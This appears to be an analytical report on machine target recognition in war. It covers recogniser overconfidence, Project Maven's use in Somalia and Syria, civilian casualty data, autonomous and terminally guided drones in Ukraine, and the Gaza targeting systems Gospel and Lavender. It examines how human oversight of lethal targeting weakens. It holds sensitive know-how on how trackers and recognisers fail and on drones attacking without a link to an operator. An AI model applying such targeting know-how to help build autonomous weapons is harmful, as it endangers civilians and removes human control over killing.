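To turn raw scores into percentages, a typical network raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If a picture of a tank gets a raw score of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "background", the powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so "tank" gets 54.6 out of 63, or 87%. The usual measure of error in training is the negative logarithm of the correct label's share, here −ln(0.87), or 0.14. If the weights grow until the raw scores double to 8, 4 and 0, the share for "tank" rises to 98% and the error falls to 0.02. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error, so it favors higher confidence even when the answer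 and the evidence stay the same. Networks that keep training after they label nearly all the training images correctly therefore tend to become overconfident.

The percentages must also add up to 100, so when this network processes an image of a tractor, it has to split the total among "tank", "truck" and "background". "Background" will get the highest percentage only if the training images included things like tractors.

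Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant, chosen using labelled images from outside the training set. Dividing scores of 8, 4 and 0 by two brings the model's confidence that the object is a tank back to 87%. The correction is reliable only if objects in the field look like those in the images and targets are about as common in both.

Targets are usually much rarer in the field than in the set of objects used for calibration. Suppose half of the objects in the calibration set are tanks, and reports with a score of 90% are right nine times in ten. Such a report multiplies the odds of a tank by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. If only 50 of 10,000 objects in the field are tanks, the odds start at 1:199, and the same report raises them to 9:199, a probability of about 4%, although the screen still shows 90%.

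An experimental US Air Force target recogniser performed poorly after its viewing angle changed. Its developers first gave it slanting views from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. According to Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that it estimated its accuracy at 90%. Operators who trusted that estimate would have expected about 10 errors in every 100 reports, rather than about 75.

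Simpson said the algorithm wasn't to blame, because its developers had trained it on the wrong data. That explains the algorithm's low accuracy better than its high confidence. More data would have fixed the errors at this particular angle, but unless the software can also detect unfamiliar input, it could make similar errors with the same high confidence when used with a new sensor.

The confidence score matters to oversight because it may be the operator's only guide to how far to trust a box. In the automation bias experiments of the 1990s, the students who followed bad advice had reliable gauges that contradicted it. When a recogniser is overconfident, its score instead makes a wrong identification look more reliable than it is.

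### What the near-perfect radar scores left out

By 2020, published methods averaged about 99% on the easiest ten-vehicle version of the MSTAR radar test. The ten types were nearly all military, and only the truck and the bulldozer resembled civilian vehicles. The test did not require networks to reject other civilian vehicles, such as buses.

The network could also score well by learning the background, as Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf had warned. Neural networks are especially prone to this because they use whatever predicts the label. If every howitzer in the training images stands on the same stretch of grass, the network can learn to recognize the grass instead of the howitzer. It will still label the test images correctly because the howitzers in them stand on the same grass. In the field, it may then miss a howitzer on gravel or report a tractor on similar grass as a howitzer.

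As late as 2026, unfamiliar viewing angles still caused trouble for learned recognisers. An enemy also deliberately changes the conditions with nets, extra metal and decoys. A decoy only needs the features that the network has learned to associate with a tank. One drone crew may see through a decoy that fools another, but drones running the same version of a recogniser are likely to make the same mistake.

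Zhou and colleagues reviewed about 260 research contributions on radar recognition and think that AI's huge potential for radar images "remains locked". The newest work trains large general-purpose models, which should help with the shortage of examples. But Zhou and colleagues still say that an effective system must, among other things, generalise to new targets, conditions and sensors and withstand jamming, and they call for larger datasets and fairer benchmarks. They cover static images and leave moving targets to other reviews, although a drone operator often needs to find moving vehicles.

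Wang and colleagues are trying to make a network's reasoning visible. Their method breaks the network's internal features into components with a physical meaning, such as a corner or cylinder that reflects radar in a characteristic way, and adds these up with weights that a person can read. They compare it to recognising an apple by giving 35% of the weight to red colour, 40% to round shape and 25% to small size. An analyst could then check whether a "corner" is where a tank would have one. This might reveal a network that had learned to recognise the grass in the background instead of the target, but it wouldn't expose a good decoy, which has the right corners. An analyst with ten seconds per target would also have no time to read the explanation.

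### Maven's first recognisers in Somalia

The Pentagon wanted Maven because its drones filmed more video than people could watch. In one case Manson described to Bateman, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, proposed having software look for objects first. For $120,000, a start-up trained a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book.

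Work wanted the software in the field by the end of the year. In December the team first deployed it at an airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab in a war that attracted relatively little attention. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration work, called the war there "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, according to Shabibi.

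The operators soon disconnected the software because it was marking everything. The team then sent someone who understood the work of watching drone video and helped the operators adjust the software. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Kraus adds that Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time.

Software that is usually wrong can still be useful if an operator can dismiss its mistakes at a glance, because finding a hidden gunman is worth checking several false boxes. The operators in Somalia were also free to be sceptical of Maven because their old way of working didn't need it. They could unplug the machine, which gave them as complete a power to refuse as any operators in this history.

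### Google's withdrawal and Palantir's platform

Google was one of Maven's early developers. When its employees discovered this in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Google's algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. According to Kraus, another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

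The protest delayed Maven but didn't determine whether the Pentagon would use such software. After an American drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have been alive if Google's resistance hadn't delayed the project. Software that spotted bystanders might have helped, but nobody has shown that Maven's would have, and its accuracy at the time gives little reason to think so.

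Cukor had wanted Google to provide a digital map on which an operator could click a white dot and get a target's coordinates. He turned to Palantir, a data analysis company, for this map, which became the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the platform from Maven's recognisers, which are only one of the sources that feed it. At Central Command, the platform drew on 179 sources in 2024. When a recogniser finds a possible target in a satellite image or drone video, a yellow box appears on the user's screen. The user can select the box, compare the aircraft or launchers that could hit the target by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike from the same screen.

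A false detection is more dangerous in the Maven Smart System, where it comes with coordinates and a list of available weapons, than it was in Somalia in 2017, when it distracted someone watching a video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2026 that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The Army had good reason to stop this, because copying coordinates by hand causes errors. But each transfer had also given someone a chance to look at the target and ask about it.

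Use of Maven grew quickly. In 2020, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps destroyed a tank on a training range in North Carolina. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), quoting Bloomberg, describes this as the first American strike by soldiers on a target that an AI program had located and identified. From 2022 the corps used Maven to find Russian targets for Ukraine. It passed on 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, calling them "points of interest" so that the United States would not appear to be choosing targets. By early 2024 Maven's algorithms were locating rocket launchers in Yemen. In May 2025 the platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and NATO acquired its own version that year. Central Command used Maven on a far larger scale against Iran in 2026.

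### Accuracy in the field

Public figures for Maven's accuracy are few and mostly old. The best known come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times repeated them in 2026, with a comment by Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center makes drones for Ukraine. Manson's book gives figures for the first models, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, repeats them.

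| Date | Software and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | Maven's first models in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30% accuracy, at times below 10% |
| 2021 | Experimental Air Force recogniser after a change of angle | About 25% accuracy |
| Published 2024 | Maven overall | About 60% of objects correct, against 84% for human analysts |
| Published 2024 | Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% of objects correct |
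| 2026 | Aero Center's automatic targeting against camouflaged targets | Less than half of targets captured |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Matviyuk's figure is the share of targets his software could capture, which doesn't account for false alarms. The 2024 figures for Maven measure how often it identified objects correctly, and without the number of false reports nobody can work out how many of an operator's yellow boxes would be wrong. The later models have very likely improved. CSIS says that by all accounts the Maven Smart System performs dramatically better than in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no accuracy figure.

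A person's check may catch fewer of the software's mistakes than the comparison with human analysts suggests. If the analyst's mistakes and the software's were independent, both would be wrong about only 6% of objects (0.40 × 0.16). The true figure could be far higher, because snow that hides a tank from the software also hides it from the analyst, and a box already on the screen affects the judgment of the person who checks it.

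An army had reason to use a recogniser with 60% accuracy, even though its own analysts did much better, because most of the imagery would otherwise go unseen. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from its satellites.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most widely repeated claim for the Maven Smart System is that it reduces the staff needed for targeting. Probasco reports that in its exercises the 18th Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the American targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

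The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and Probasco compares the cells' efficiency but not how often each chose the wrong target. Much of the saving could still be harmless to oversight. Cukor has said that intelligence staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that did all the collecting would let them work about 33 times as fast without spending less time analysing each target. A hundredfold cut in staff is about three times what that would allow, so some of it would have to come from elsewhere, such as the analysis.

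Army leaders also set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour for the system, counting both the targets chosen and the targets dismissed. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. If only four of them had the authority to approve a target, they would have about 14 seconds. The Army may not have reached this goal, but it shows that the Army hoped to use much of the time saved to handle more targets.

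There is evidence that operators kept some independence. Soldiers in the corps switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, which Probasco considers justified scepticism. But one officer described to Manson agreeing with the software's conclusions "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" We can't tell from this single remark whether the officer was careless or just working through a list of obvious tanks, because we don't know how many of those detections were right or what happened to them afterwards. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of it to become automated eventually.

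Cutting staff may have weakened operators' ability to refuse Maven's output more than any habit of clicking to approve it did. The special forces in Somalia could disconnect Maven and carry on as before. A cell of 20 people that does the work of 2,000 can switch off one faulty algorithm, but it has too few people to go back to doing the whole job by hand.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected the friends' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters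 killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was to treat the vehicle as hostile, and even a recogniser that never confused a van with a rock would have made the same detection. The same ability to notice what people had overlooked, which found the person in the bushes in Somalia, here exposed three labourers to attack. Cases like this, in which the recognition was correct, are a problem for the view that better recognition will protect civilians.

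The commander decided to attack, so a human was in the loop. Nobody has made public how long the commander had to decide, what the video showed, or whether anyone tried to find out who was in the vehicle. In the middle of a raid the commander might have had very little time even without Maven, so the case isn't clear evidence that oversight had eroded. It does show that a correct detection can lead to an attack that might not otherwise have happened, and that the person approving the attack has to determine everything else that matters, such as who is in the vehicle.

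The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but has never released the results. The public didn't learn of Maven's part in the attack until Manson's book came out in 2026. The book's account of the attack also casts doubt on the Army's claim that it first struck an AI-identified target in 2020, though the claim could still hold if merely detecting a vehicle with software doesn't count as identifying it.

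### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also used Airwars' records to compare American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars collects reports of alleged American strikes, gives a range for the number of civilians killed in each, and grades the evidence. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* (2018) lists two to four civilian deaths from a strike at El Bur in April 2018. That entry is graded "Confirmed" because US Africa Command admitted, after a year of denials, that civilians had died. An entry for that October is graded "Contested" and rests on a single source's claim that a strike had injured three to five people. Shabibi's comparison uses the low end of each range for deaths. The table gives the results from Bot Mutiny and adds deaths per strike.

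| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from additional strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

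The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but this rise could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same and each strike were independent, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Airwars' records have changed over the years, too. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) put Airwars' count for the whole period since 2007 at 71 to 139, against an official count of two. The minimum for four of those years is now higher than the earlier minimum for all of them, so Airwars must have added deaths to its records since. A monitor should update its records as evidence comes in, but if later strikes got better coverage than earlier ones, part of the increase would come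 from that coverage.

Looser targeting rules are the strongest rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, for most of the Obama years American forces could target suspected al-Shabaab members only if they were a threat to the United States. After the declaration, American forces could kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less prior coordination between agencies. The administration also loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

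The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the strikes in the "before" period can help test whether the rules could account for the whole rise. The 153 strikes after Maven average 6.4 a month. If strikes had reached that rate as soon as the rules changed, the last nine months before Maven would include about 57 of the 64 earlier strikes. That would leave only seven for the previous 15 months and imply a fourteenfold jump in March 2017. If commanders took three months to start using their new freedom, the last six months would include about 38 strikes and the previous 18 months about 26, or 1.4 a month. That would be a four- to fivefold jump, which is plausible for such a large change in who could be a target.

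The rules alone could therefore explain the entire increase in strikes. They could also explain the rise in harm per strike, since the old requirement of near certainty existed to prevent that harm. Maven is a less likely cause in the early part of the "after" period, because the operators had disconnected it. It could have contributed once they began using it again, since software meant to find more targets faster would likely increase strikes. Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept, which published the investigation jointly with Airwars, named the looser rules and a greater use of private contractors as other factors.

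Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is sound, but the data could not have shown a modest reduction. If Maven had prevented a fifth of the deaths while the new rules doubled them, the total would still have risen. A Palantir spokesperson responded to the investigation by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures to support this.

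Airwars dates each strike, so a month-by-month count could show whether the rise began in the spring of 2017 or only after Maven arrived. Researchers would also need to know which strikes began with a Maven detection to isolate the system's effect, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

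## Recognition aboard drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Maven's operators usually had a working link to the drone whose video they watched. In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals along the front, and a small attack drone often loses its pilot's signal just before it reaches the target. Engineers on both sides therefore put recognition and tracking software on the drone so that it could finish the attack without the pilot. A person still picks the target in most of these attacks, but the software has reportedly picked it in a few since 2024.

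### Why jamming moved the software onto the drone

The standard weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives and that a pilot steers using video from its camera. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries the video back. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

A jammer on the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance from its transmitter. If a jammer on a tank is as powerful as the transmitter of a pilot 10 kilometres away, a drone halfway between them receives both signals equally strongly. One kilometre from the tank, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the pilot's commands (9² ÷ 1²), and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times as strong. Radios can resist some jamming by hopping between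 frequencies, but the link is still weakest at the end of the attack. The pilot can also lose the video when the drone dives behind trees or a hill, even without jamming.

Jamming gave both armies a strong reason to let onboard software finish an attack without the pilot, but fibre-optic drones were an alternative. Both armies turned to them when they had trouble getting the software to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. These drones unspool a thin cable that carries the commands and the video, so a radio jammer can't block them. The cable adds weight and can snag, but while it holds, the pilot can steer the drone away until the moment of impact.

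### A strike with terminal guidance

A reconnaissance drone has found a tank at the edge of a wood, and a commander has approved an attack. A pilot flies an FPV drone towards it. About a kilometre out, the software draws a box around the tank, and the pilot confirms the target. A tracker then keeps the tank in the middle of the picture and steers the drone, but the pilot can still cancel the attack.

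If jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator 400 metres from a tank, and the drone is flying at 25 metres a second, nobody can call off the attack in the last 16 seconds. The drone hits the tank even if the crew climb out with their hands up or a farmer's car stops beside it.

With terminal guidance, a drone that loses its link to the operator usually goes on to attack instead of missing, as it usually did before. The operator's inability to call off the attack is a real but limited loss of control, because a person chose the target less than a minute earlier and an artillery crew can't recall a shell either.

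Pilots also make their last decision further from the target than before. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, reports that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. The longer range helps the pilot choose before the jamming gets too strong. In the example above, the noise is about 1,000 times as strong as the commands at 300 metres but only 81 times at one kilometre.

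A pilot who locks on from farther away sees the target in less detail. With a camera 1,280 pixels wide and a 30-degree view, a seven-metre tank is about 56 pixels long at 300 metres and 17 pixels long at one kilometre. If the link fails straight after the lock, the drone flies alone for 40 seconds from one kilometre, compared with 12 seconds from 300 metres. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, quotes a speaker who praises software that draws a box around a target a kilometre away even when "you" may not see it. A pilot who can't see the target is approving the software's detection without being able to check it.

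### How a tracker holds a lock and loses it

A tracker follows where the object in the box has moved, which is simpler than identifying the object, as a recogniser does. When the pilot confirms the target, the tracker stores the part of the picture inside the box. In the next frame, it compares the stored patch with each position in a window around the last one and moves the box to the best match. The autopilot turns the drone to bring the box back to the centre, and the cycle repeats perhaps 30 times a second.

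The stored patch has to change because the tank gets bigger as the drone approaches. At 25 metres a second, the tank takes 20 seconds to double in size between 1,000 and 500 metres, but only one second between 50 and 25. A common solution is to blend a little of each new frame into the patch:

new patch = (1 − η) × old patch + η × current view

If η is 0.05, the original picture makes up 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of the patch after one second. If smoke hides the tank for that second, the other 79% is smoke, and the tracker may start to follow the smoke instead. Engineers can program the tracker to stop blending whenever the match is poor, but the match also gets worse in the last second of a successful attack, when the tank's appearance is changing fastest.

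A gust of wind that turns the same camera by two degrees between frames shifts the picture by about 85 pixels, or five times the length of the distant tank. The search window must be wide enough to include the tank's new position, but a wider window takes in more objects that resemble the tank.

The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Drift of this kind or a fault elsewhere in the guidance could explain the swerve. Hitting debris is harmless, but if the same thing happens in a village after the link has failed, the drone attacks something that nobody approved, even though a human was in the loop when it locked on.

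### Hit rates with and without the software

The best-known figures come from the same CSIS study, which drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The figures cover autonomous navigation, including the final approach to the target.

| | Pilot alone | With autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that succeed | About 10–20% | About 70–80% |
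| Average drones per success, calculated from those rates | 5–10 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Drones per target, as reported | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Time to train an operator | Extensive flight hours | 30 minutes to one day |

The calculated and reported numbers of drones agree well. The study's summary that success becomes three to four times as likely fits less well, because that is too low for anything but a rise from 20% to about 70%. All of these figures are estimates from people who build or use the drones, not trial results, and a strike could count as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius". But the reported improvement is so large that there would be a strong reason to adopt the software even if the figures were greatly exaggerated.

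These rates measure how often the drone reached what a person had chosen, whether or not the choice was right. The short training therefore matters, because a soldier with one day's instruction can approve a box but may not be able to fly the drone by hand when the box is wrong.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

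### What camouflage does to recognition

According to the study, the software also counters camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye. But Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the drone maker Aero Center, said in a 2026 Military Times article that automatic targeting captured less than half of targets because of camouflage. His account is more believable, because a manufacturer has little reason to understate what its product can do, and CSIS itself lists camouflaged targets among those the software has difficulty tracking.

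Besides using nets and decoys, soldiers can avoid recognition by driving ordinary cars. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers as very achievable for a drone, because little else on the battlefield looks like them. But both armies depend on civilian vehicles to reach the front, and a drone could hardly tell that a van was military unless soldiers in uniform got into it. Leaving vans off the target list would spare much of the enemy's transport, but including them would lead drones to attack civilians.

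### A strike in which the drone picks the target

In the other kind of strike, people make their decisions before the drone starts searching for targets. They load pictures of the ground along its route, mark an area and choose which kinds of object it may attack. The drone navigates without satellites by comparing its camera's view with the stored pictures. Once it reaches the marked area, its recogniser scores each object it finds, and the drone dives at one that scores above the threshold.

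If a drone has no radio, nobody can stop its attack after launch. With a radio, an operator can stop the attack until the link fails or somebody switches the drone into a mode that ignores the link. Whoever launches a drone without a radio, or switches one into that mode, doesn't yet know what it will hit.

False alarms also become more serious. In the earlier example of 50 targets among 10,000 objects, only 18% of the recogniser's reports were correct. An operator could dismiss the rest, but a drone that dived at the first object reported would usually hit the wrong thing. That might be a burnt-out truck on a stretch of front that civilians have left, or a delivery van in a town.

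Russia's V2U is the best-known drone of this type. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was actively using it on the Sumy front, in north-eastern Ukraine, and that it could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Its computer is built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, made for robots and other machines that process camera images. The drone can carry up to 3.5 kilograms and fly for an hour at 60 kilometres an hour (Militarnyi, *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*), so a target could be up to an hour's flight from the person who launched it.

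UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* notes that an operator can take manual control of the V2U through the mobile phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. Some V2U attacks may therefore have had a person in the loop. The drone's components show what it can do, but not how often Russian crews let it choose its own targets, and nobody has published how often it chooses correctly.

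### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a later Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

A New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relied on Ukrainian officials and specialists who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything. Investigators could read the unencrypted memory of its Jetson Orin computer, which held pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of target to attack.

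They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station and that the software was to choose the exact target there, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a nearby building and blew up before it reached a tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the deaths were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

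All of the investigators were Ukrainian, and the newspaper's photographs show two drones other than the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the photographs were its own, but that doesn't establish what the software did with them. The missing antennas are stronger evidence, since a pilot can't steer a drone that can't receive commands.

The deaths are weaker evidence that removing the pilot made the attack more dangerous. A person had already chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, and the drone killed people because it flew into the wrong place, not because it misidentified a person as a propane tank. A pilot with live video might have seen the people and turned the drone away, or might have steered it round the building and into the tanks, which could have killed more people.

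Cutting the radio link had another advantage for Russia. Many drone detectors work by picking up radio signals, and three days before the attack, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new Molniyas might evade them. An army therefore has a reason to fly drones without a remote pilot even where nobody is jamming radio signals.

### Ukraine's test and its drones

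Ukraine may have let drones choose whom to kill. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had gone to the front near Bakhmut in 2024 in a "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy everything they found in a set area. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no video or connection of any kind once the mode was on, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

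The only source for this account is a man who sells drones. If it is true, the death count must have come from somewhere other than the drones, which sent nothing back. Another drawback of cutting the link is that nobody can review afterwards what the software attacked or why.

Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the trial. Matviyuk, the company's director, said in 2026 that its operators always command the final strike, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". If the company tried full autonomy once and then went back to human selection, the two statements are consistent except for the word "always".

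By late 2026 the two armies had these kinds of drone in use or on trial:

| Drone | Who picks the target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones with terminal guidance, both sides | Pilot | In wide use |
| Bumblebee, Ukraine | Pilot or software | In use with the Khartiia brigade |
| V2U, Russia | Software, with a manual option | In use since at least 2025 |
| Molniya with a Jetson computer, Russia | A person picks the place, the software the object | On trial since May 2026, in repeated attacks |
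| Ukrainian drones over Crimea | Software | On trial in 2026, with no reported deaths |

Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes the Bumblebee. Soldiers of the brigade said in March 2026 that the drone could tell a particular target from others in its database, lock on and attack, with or without a pilot and under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Their account does not establish how often the brigade uses it without a pilot.

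Russia is putting similar technology into bigger weapons. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, says that Russian drones and missiles already lock onto targets and continue after losing contact with their operators. It cites reports from Ukrainian intelligence for its claims about weapons that also search for and choose their targets.

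### What Delta adds

The people who approve Ukrainian strikes can draw on more than the drone's video. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite pictures, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. According to CSIS, it also has friend-or-foe identification, AI analysis of live video and tools that keep drones out of each other's way. Russia is building an equivalent, Svod, and its drone units use another system, Glaz/Groza. Americans are debating whether such software should count as a weapon.

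Delta can improve a decision before the attack. A pilot who sees only a vehicle in a box could learn from Delta that a friendly unit is on the same road. But once the link to the drone has failed, nothing Delta's users learn can reach the drone. The information behind the attack becomes more out of date the longer the drone flies alone, and it can be most of an hour old if the drone searches an area.

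### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

In July 2026 Bondar and Mande wrote for CSIS that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone, though Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the paper they wrote that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

The first statement is still defensible because their standard is demanding. It requires a drone to receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and decide how to attack it. The people who launched the Molniyas had chosen the petrol station and loaded the pictures of the route. Meduza also reports that until then machine vision had been used on a large scale only at the end of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. Both countries, it reports, were still experimenting with AI in several drone models.

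The statement no longer holds under the usual definition, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets once activated. A Molniya without an antenna does this if the investigators are right about its software, and Russia sent such drones in waves at a city of several hundred thousand people. Calling them experimental doesn't change whether anyone could have stopped them. Harpy has also long searched an area for a kind of target that its crew chose beforehand, but it can only find radars that are transmitting, while a camera-guided drone can look for anything its makers have pictures of.

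### Why people still pick most targets

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace targeting by humans. The incentives are strong. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, a single drone strike can occupy up to six people, and the Ukrainian military's central aim is to replace people on the battlefield with machines. In early 2025 Ukraine also had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so there was little formal policy to restrain units.

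Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to an operator, partly because operators are better at picking targets. If a drone hits 75% of the targets that a person picks, but its recogniser finds at most half of the targets, then without the person it would hit no more than about 37%. This estimate combines rough figures from two sources, but it explains why a commander with a working link to the drone would want a pilot to choose.

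Without a link, a 37% success rate is still better than the 10% to 20% that CSIS reports for pilots without autonomous navigation. Whether jamming removes people from the decision therefore depends largely on where it cuts the link. If the link lasts until the drone is close enough to lock on, the army does better with a person choosing the target. The army does better with the software if jamming starts further out, at least by its own count of enemy losses, which does not include bystanders.

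Longer lock-on ranges and fibre-optic cables help people keep choosing the targets, but better recognition weakens the military reason for leaving that choice to them. Matviyuk already considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where the targets are in the open, and supports using people "less and less" to operate drones. Concern for civilians would remain a reason to keep the operator, but commanders would then have to accept fewer hits. They have not had to do so yet because the software performs poorly.

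## Approving target lists in Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

Ukrainian drone pilots mostly choose their targets one at a time, but in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, people approved targets from long lists that software had helped draw up. The Israeli and American militaries both used decision-support systems, so both had a human in the loop. Israeli reviewers reportedly spent seconds on each name. The American military bombed a school even though it had records showing that the target was a school.

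### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two main systems to nominate targets in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marks people as potential targets.

The Israeli military has acknowledged Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. In a November 2023 statement on its website, the military said that Gospel gave recommendations to human analysts, and that the goal was a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. This is an odd goal if analysts are meant to check the software, because matches become more common both when the software improves and when analysts stop disagreeing with it, and counting them can't show which has happened.

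Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

Lavender has much in common with a learned recogniser, although it does not look for shapes in images. Its developers trained it on data about known militants, and it looked for other people with similar traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or changing phones often. One officer said the developers had counted employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry as militants in the training data. Software trained on those labels would tend to mark police and civil defence workers as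 militants too.

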